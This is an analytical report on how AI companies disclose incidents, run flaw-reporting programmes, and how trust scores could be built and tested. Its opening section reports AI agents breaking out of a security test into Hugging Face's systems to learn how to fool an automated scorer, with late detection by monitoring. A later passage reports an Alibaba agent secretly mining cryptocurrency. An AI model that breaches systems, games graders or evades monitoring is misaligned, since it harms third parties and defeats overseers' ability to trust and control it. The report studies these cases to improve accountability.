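In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned about it in stages.

| Date | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible and gave preliminary findings |
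| 28 July | OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face published a technical account that included code |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented more details at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report; METR and Redwood Research published a separate one of 91 pages |

On 20 July, OpenAI's security team linked the company's models to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced the link the next day in its first statement, which it labelled preliminary. A week later, it corrected the statement to say that what it had called a "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

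Detection was much slower. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

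The July statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. Readers learned only on 26 August that another team had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI then conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. This admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company.

Forlini pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. The test comes with standard prompts, which companies can use as they are or change. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether OpenAI's instructions contributed to the outcome. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the missing prompt.

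Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had unusual access as outside investigators. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they returned twice because their draft reports had raised questions about the data, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set.

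In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR's main contribution was to correct this explanation. It concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed that motive. In its August account, OpenAI also described the agents' concern with the scorer, but it still listed looking up solutions as a primary motive.

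The investigators did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and they did not see its report before publication. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR says the text notes every redaction important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators also relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the transcripts. They acknowledged that some of their wording was affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

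Outsiders examined much of what happened and part of why it happened, but the evidence on remedy and prevention comes mainly from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It bases this claim on running the monitor over old records, already knowing what to look for. A stronger test would use attempts that the monitor's designers had not seen.

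### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

Developers can also learn about a flaw before it harms anyone. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. In the AIID's terms, a flaw is an issue until someone connects it to a harmful event.

In computer security, the usual method is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a weakness privately, the company gets time to repair it, and the finder or company then publishes the details. The CERT Coordination Center, which helped establish the practice, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A bug bounty adds a cash reward for valid reports. Many programmes also offer "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow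 the rules.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying for them, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 48 of the companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws, and the study counted how often their policies accepted or excluded different kinds of flaw.

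| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers or other means | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Amazon said that some bad outputs had no clear security impact. Google's first reason would not apply to the AI scribe, because the doctor uses the software but the error is in the patient's record. A security team might still reject her complaint because it considers the error a hallucination, so the firm also needs a channel for ordinary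 complaints.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 AIID incidents linked to companies in their sample and found that most of the incidents concerned the safety of a system's content. The channels are therefore least reliable for the kinds of failure that appear most often in the database.

Nine companies actively invited reports of AI flaws and explained which ones they wanted: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Atlassian, Priceline and Skyscanner. Anthropic asked for reports on any safety concern about its Claude models, and Google had a separate programme for abuse risks. Even these nine exclude some flaws, so they don't pay for every kind of report.

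In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws. The scope included agents that take harmful actions but still excluded general jailbreaks. A prompt injection has to work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it rules out some serious flaws. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an attacker can easily send 100 emails.

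*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for handling flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. This system would address a common problem with AI, where a flaw in one company's model can also affect products that other companies have built on it, and similar models may have the same flaw.

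A programme for reporting flaws can also lead to better warnings instead of a repaired model. In August 2024, 495 people took part in a bounty on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from the model's safety programme paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to say more about its purpose, abilities or hazards. The panel judged whether users had adequate warning, which avoided arguments over whether every bad answer was a bug.

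### Measuring the speed of a response

Security programmes commonly record how long it takes for someone to first reply to a report, for staff to decide whether it is valid, and for a fix to become available. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied, 65% of those that mentioned AI included a commitment on timing, compared with 31% of the others. These commitments ranged from fixed periods such as 90 days to "as soon as possible", and they don't show how quickly the companies responded.

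Average repair times can hide unresolved reports. If a company received 100 valid reports, fixed 40 of them in a median of 10 days and left 60 open for a year, it could truthfully advertise a median repair time of 10 days for fixed flaws. The share fixed within 90 days, at most 40%, would give a fairer picture. An automatic email can also produce an excellent acknowledgement time without anyone reading the report.

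The time a company takes to notice an incident should be measured separately from the time it takes to disclose it, as in the Medicare case. OpenAI made a public disclosure one day after it linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, but ten days after the agents first got in.

### Does responding prevent repeat failures?

Inviting reports helps companies find flaws. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bounties increased the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than internal security work. But these results don't measure how much harm was prevented, and a report achieves little if the company ignores it. When researchers told the suppliers of several commercial language systems about an attack that used invisible characters, most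 of the suppliers did not fix the flaw at the time.

Aviation has better evidence. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. To learn from a near miss, people therefore had to recognise what could have gone wrong as well as record the event.

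Since 1976, the United States has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator and removes names from the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The system has produced many safety alerts, but its effect on accident rates is hard to isolate, as is the effect of aviation's shared accident records.

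AI lacks several of the conditions that make aviation incident reporting work. Pilots are trained witnesses who usually know that something went wrong, whereas a patient may never see the false sentence in her medical record. NASA, which collects the pilots' reports, is separate from the regulator that punishes pilots, but most AI flaw reports go straight to the company that built the product. The AIID's editors also have no power to order repairs, as the aviation regulator can when an aircraft part is dangerous. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for a lesson to stay relevant for years, while an AI developer may replace a model within months.

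The aviation evidence supports sharing failures in enough detail for others to recognise the danger. It doesn't show that a public statement by itself makes an AI product safer. A direct test would compare how often similar faults returned, per million uses, at companies that did and did not investigate them. It would need to account for how careful each company is, since careful companies are probably more likely to investigate.

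### What a response costs

The most predictable burden of answering reports is the staff time it takes. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of invalid reports on the bounty platform HackerOne, describes reviewing as slow and expensive, and notes a growing number of spam and AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used software project curl, has complained that such reports waste his reviewers' time.

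Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 50 of which are valid, and each takes half an hour to assess. It spends 500 hours, or 10 for every valid report. A filter that removed 90% of the invalid reports and 20% of the valid ones would leave 135 to read. The company would then spend under two hours per valid report, but it would miss 10 real flaws. It could catch some of these by having staff read a random sample of the rejected reports, and all those that allege serious injury.

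McGregor thinks legal exposure keeps many companies from sharing incidents. That exposure is greatest when a company explains the cause, but it can often tell people how to protect themselves before it knows who was at fault. For instance, the scribe's supplier could ask doctors to check notes from a particular version before it knows whether the speech recognition or the language model caused the errors. If the supplier stays silent in the meantime, more patients may receive false records.

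A response can also be mainly publicity. Knightscope ended its report on an injured child by stating its goal of halving crime in the United States. OpenAI used its first statement on Hugging Face to argue that defenders need advanced cyber models and invite them to apply for access to OpenAI's own. These passages don't help anyone prevent a repeat, though they don't make the rest of either statement false.

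Readers can look for promises that someone could later check the company kept. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An auditor with access to the alert logs could check whether staff do this. Knightscope's commitment to "continuous improvement" doesn't name a specific action that an auditor could check.

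## Building or judging a trust score

A hospital comparing suppliers of AI scribes could use a trust score instead of reading every incident record and company statement. Nobody seems to have published a formula that combines incident counts with response rates. The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), whose reviewers read a summary of each company's incidents and responses and give letter grades using their own judgement.

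### What the score should predict

"Trust" can mean several things, so whoever builds a score should first name an outcome that somebody could later observe. The hospital might want to know how many serious errors to expect per 10,000 consultations next year, or whether the supplier would warn it within days of finding a fault. These questions need different evidence, since a supplier that never answers its email could still make a very accurate scribe.

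Some products called trust scores address neither question. Collibra's *AI trust score* rates how ready an organisation's own AI systems are for use. AstraBastion's *Trust Engine* recalculates a score after each security event or change in compliance, using internal data rather than public incident records.

The builder also has to choose whether to score companies or products. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, but a hospital buys a particular product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

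### Disclosure, conduct and harm

Disclosure is what a company publishes, such as a safety policy or an account of an incident. Conduct is what it does, such as how quickly it repairs a fault. Harm is what happens to people who use or encounter its products. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held over a million records, including users' conversations. The researchers could not find a security contact, so they messaged many email addresses and LinkedIn profiles they had guessed. DeepSeek never replied, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the database was closed to outsiders within about half an hour. DeepSeek would score badly on response rate and very well on repair time, but neither measure would show how many conversations strangers had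 already read.

Meta's record on children shows a similar split. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta full credit for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave Meta a D− for current harms. One of them cited a New Mexico jury's finding that Meta had endangered children, which led to $375 million in penalties.

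### What existing ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each letter grade has a numerical value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

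| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D− |

The index's text also gives OpenAI a C+, but the C in its table fits the score better, since a C+ corresponds to 2.3.

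The indicator "Major Safety Incidents & Response" is new in this edition. For each company, the institute lists publicly reported incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, and describes the company's response. It gives no formula and doesn't adjust for the number of users. The indicator is one of nine under current harms, so it would make up less than 2% of the overall score if every indicator in that domain had equal weight. Its real influence is probably larger, because reviewers cited incidents to explain several low grades, including xAI's F, which followed reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of children on a large scale.

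The list also mixes different kinds of event. It includes cyberattacks against DeepSeek and Mistral. It puts the lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots under Google DeepMind, although Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models. Counting the entries would give a poor measure of the harm each company had caused.

A separate indicator, under information sharing, covers how companies report serious incidents to governments and to each other. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but it found that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on people who had misused their models. Those reports are useful, but they mostly describe what hackers and propagandists did, and a company could publish them regularly without discussing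 its own errors.

Wang and colleagues measured almost only what companies disclosed. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering topics such as security testing and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. They did not count news reports or outside analysis.

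OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies averaged only 34% on inviting outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

The lowest average was for protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its other figures support 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or about 17%.

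The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired this method, uses 100 indicators of how open developers are about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Wang and colleagues note that all such ratings are limited because outsiders can't see most of what happens inside the companies.

The news site Cybernews has ranked 500 AI companies on trust, with Google's Gemini in first place. According to ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure*, public reviews make up 35% of the score and security 20%. The security portion depends on whether a company has a bug bounty, a recognised security certificate and a web page about trust. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, apparently describing the same ranking, reports an average score of 56 for firms with up to ten employees and 82 for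 those with more than 5,000. Larger firms may be safer, but they can also more easily afford certificates and staff to write trust pages.

### Adjusting for use and severity

This invented formula gives a score out of 100:

S = 100 × [0.7(1 − *h*) + 0.3*r*]

Here *r* is the company's response rate and *h* is its harm relative to the worst company, which always has an *h* of 1. Harm accounts for 70% of the score and responses for 30%. Company A has a popular chatbot, and company B has a much smaller one. A user-month is one person using the product in one month.

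| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 5 |
| Incidents with a response | 4 | 0 |
| Response rate (*r*) | 0.1 | 0 |
| User-months | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| *h* from the number of incidents | 1 | 0.125 |
| **Score from the number of incidents** | **3** | **61** |
| Incidents per million user-months | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| *h* from the incident rate | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Score from the incident rate** | **45** | **0** |

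Company B appears far more trustworthy than Company A if the scorer uses raw incident counts, but far less trustworthy if the scorer divides those counts by use. Dividing by use is fairer, provided the database is equally likely to record both companies' incidents.

In the MIT AI Risk Repository's analysis of incidents since 2015 involving the ten most frequently named developers, OpenAI had the largest share (14%), followed by Meta (10%). OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT. A trust score based on these counts would partly measure how many people used ChatGPT.

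Weighting incidents by severity can reverse the order again. Suppose 10 of A's incidents caused serious injury and the other 30 were minor, while all five of B's were minor. If a serious incident counts as five minor ones, A has the equivalent of 80 minor incidents, or 0.08 per million user-months, and still does better than B. If it counts as ten, A has the equivalent of 130, or 0.13 per million user-months, and does worse. The rates are equal at a weight of seven, but data cannot establish the right weight. The scorer should therefore show deaths and serious injuries separately instead of hiding this choice in a total.

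Comparing every company with the worst one also makes each company's score depend on other companies' incident rates. If B had two incidents instead of five, A would tie with B for the worst rate, and A's score would fall from 45 to 3. If a third company with 1 incident per million user-months joined the ranking, A would rise to 70 and B to 63. A fixed standard avoids these jumps. For example, *h* could be 1 for any company with at least 0.2 incidents per million user-months and fall in proportion below that. The Future of Life Institute also asks its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards instead of ranking them against each other.

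### When a company reports its own incidents

Suppose company A searches its logs, finds 20 incidents that nobody outside had noticed, and publishes them. It now has 60 incidents, or 0.06 per million user-months, so its *h* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the scorer doesn't count the publication as a response, A's response rate falls to 4 ÷ 60 and its score is:

100 × [0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.067] = 30

A has lost 15 points by disclosing 20 incidents, while a rival that never looked for incidents would have lost none. If all 20 disclosures count as responses, A's response rate rises to 40%, but its score still falls from 45 to 40.

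Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If harm counted for 60% of the score and responses for 40%, A would score 40 both before and after publishing. With equal weights, A's score would rise from 35 to 40, but a company could then gain points by publishing dozens of trivial incidents with a short explanation of each.

It is safer to leave incidents that only the company reported out of both *h* and *r*, and to credit them under disclosure. A's score would then stay at 45. Deaths and serious injuries should still count as harm whoever reported them first, or a company could improve its record by announcing a fatal accident before the press did.

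Human reviewers can credit candour more easily than a formula can. During training, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and the researchers described the episode in a paper. The Future of Life Institute lists it among Alibaba's incidents, but reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed it". A formula that only counted incidents would have lowered Alibaba's score.

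### Missing information

Suppose a company meets four of ten indicators, fails one, and has published nothing about the other five. It scores 40% if missing evidence counts as failure, and 80% if the scorer ignores the unknown indicators. Its true score could be from 40% to 90%. Publishing that range is more honest than choosing a single figure, and gives the company a reason to supply the evidence.

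Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure. This is reasonable for a test of whether companies publicly account for their promises, but a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. For example, a company may have good reasons to keep security details private.

Companies automatically got points for some indicators that did not apply to them. This helped raise the average for labelling AI-generated sound and images to 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that made models for generating them. Leaving out indicators that don't apply would be fairer, because a company that makes only text models has done nothing to earn points for labelling images.

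A single missing result can greatly change an average score. The Future of Life Institute gives scores from HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. Google's Gemini model has a score of 0.00 on the test for social bias and an average of 0.87, which is the average of its other four scores. The average of all five is 0.70. Somebody apparently treated the zero as missing, perhaps because the test had not run properly. Leaving it out is sensible in that case, but it means Gemini ties with xAI's Grok, at 0.87, instead of coming close to Mistral's model, at 0.67.

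Information is also rarely missing at random. The Stanford HAI report found that nearly all leading developers publish results from tests of their models' abilities, but few publish results from tests of responsible AI. If a scorer fills a gap with the average of the published results, a company with a bad result can benefit by withholding it.

Some gaps have legal or political causes. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones. The Future of Life Institute thinks this may partly reflect their different regulations, so it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and taking part is one of the indicators, so a company can lose credit for not answering. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement, which the institute promotes, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Readers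 who disagree with the statement may not want endorsing it to affect a safety grade.

A trust score also needs a rule for handling old evidence. AstraBastion offers several, the simplest being S(*t*) = S₀ − *kt*, where S₀ is the original score, *t* is the time since the assessment and *k* is the number of points lost per unit of time. If *k* is 2 points a month, a score of 80 falls to 56 after a year without a new assessment. This encourages a company to update its evidence, but the score falls even if the product is as safe as before. Showing the original 80 with its assessment date would make the age of the evidence clear without suggesting that the product had become less safe.

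### Setting the weights

The weights in a trust score determine how far strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. In the invented formula, a company that answers every incident gains 30 points, the same as it would gain by cutting its *h* by about 0.43. The scorer should be willing to defend that trade-off to someone the product has harmed.

Giving every indicator the same weight is also a choice, and it makes commitments with more indicators count for more. Wang and colleagues use seven indicators for public reporting and two for inviting outsiders to report flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI's score would rise from 83% to 85%. Scores could change more for companies whose performance varies more between commitments.

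The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. Reviewers can therefore give more weight to a child's death than to a missing watermark, which a fixed formula might not do. But two reviewers may weight the same evidence differently, and an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

Its overall score gives each domain a sixth of the weight. Under this rule, Meta comes fourth, ahead of Z.ai, although Z.ai has the better grade for current harms. If each letter grade is converted to its numerical value, Z.ai would overtake Meta when current harms made up more than about 44% of the total. A buyer who cares mainly about harm to users could reasonably prefer that ranking.

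### Testing the score

Four tests can show whether a trust score is good enough to use: whether raters agree, whether the score stays stable under different weights, whether it predicts later incidents, and whether it is hard to game.

**Agreement between raters.** Two people should reach similar results from the same evidence. Two of the researchers on the White House study scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. That sounds high, but two people choosing between yes and no will often agree by chance. If both said yes about 53% of the time, they would agree by chance on about half of the scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be:

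(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

This is well below 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The researchers settled the 117 disagreements by discussion, so the final scores should be better than the first ones. But the disagreements averaged about seven per company, or 24 percentage points of its score. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are only one indicator apart, so their exact order means little.

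The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. This may help them be frank, but it means outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers agreed. The institute could publish the range of grades for each company without naming the reviewers.

**Stability under other weights.** The scorer should recalculate the scores under several reasonable sets of weights and report which companies change rank. In the invented example, A beats B under any weights when the scorer uses incident rates. With raw counts, B wins unless harm is weighted below about 10%. The choice to divide incidents by use therefore affects the ranking much more than whether harm counts for 60% or 80%.

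Scores can also change between editions because the method changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.10 and xAI 1.23. A year later they scored 2.28 and 0.65. The institute had changed its indicators by then, and xAI had not answered the latest survey. xAI's drop is large, and reviewers gave specific reasons for its low grades, but OpenAI's gain of 0.18 could be due to the new method.

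**Prediction of later incidents.** A scorer could calculate scores from evidence available at the end of 2025 and compare them with harm per user in 2026. The scores should predict harm better than a simple measure such as each company's incident rate in the previous year, or the extra indicators add nothing to the prediction. With only nine companies, a rank correlation between score and harm below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so several years of data or separate scores for individual products would help.

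The later incidents should come from a source that doesn't depend on a company's openness, such as compulsory crash reports. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in the 2026 index, and both disclosed soon afterwards that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A company that tests less has less to disclose, so these disclosures don't necessarily show that the index failed.

**Resistance to gaming.** Whoever publishes a score should first try to raise it without making anyone safer. Company B could answer all five of its incidents with the same paragraph about taking safety seriously. Its response rate would go from 0 to 100% and its score from 0 to 30, the same score A got after publishing 20 incidents it had found itself. If A answered all 40 of its original incidents this way, its score would rise from 45 to 72.

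A scorer can reduce this effect by giving a quarter of the credit for a response for each of the four things a full answer should cover: what happened, why, the remedy and prevention. A template that covered only one of them would raise B's score to 7.5 instead of 30. A skilled press office could still write something plausible on all four, so the scorer should credit a remedy only when there is evidence that the company carried it out.

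Companies can also inflate their usage figures. If A counted every registered account instead of the people who used the product each month, it might report 2,000 million user-months instead of 1,000 million. Its incident rate would halve and its score would rise from 45 to 59. The scorer should apply the same definition of a user to all companies and, if possible, compare their figures with independent estimates.

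### One score or several indicators

The best argument for a single score is that buyers need something they can use. A school choosing a chatbot can't study 37 indicators for each of nine companies. If its staff get only a table of indicators, they will still have to combine them, perhaps by looking only at one or two familiar rows. A published formula at least lets others criticise the weights.

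A simple ranking can also put public pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an index that has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. This shows that a rating can help campaigners, but not that a single number predicts harm.

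The argument for separate indicators is that an average can hide the fact a buyer most needs. Meta has a better overall grade than Alibaba (D+ to D−) but a worse grade for current harms (D− to C−), so a buyer's choice between them depends on which grade they use. A formula can also let a high disclosure score cancel out a poor harm score, even though openness doesn't make up for the harm a false medical record does to a patient.

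For the two invented companies, a short table contains more useful information than scores of 45 and 0:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by outsiders | 40 | 5 |
| Incidents per million user-months | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 95% range for that rate | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Incidents with an official response | 4 of 40 | 0 of 5 |
| Incidents found and published by the company | 20 | None |

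The ranges overlap, so B's product may be no more dangerous than A's, but the scores don't show this. The table also lists A's 20 self-reports without counting them against A.

A buyer can still decide quickly from such a table by setting minimum requirements. The hospital could reject any scribe that fails the hospital's accuracy test, even if the supplier has an excellent trust page. It could also reject any supplier that won't agree in the contract to report serious faults within three days, and then choose among the rest on price and convenience.
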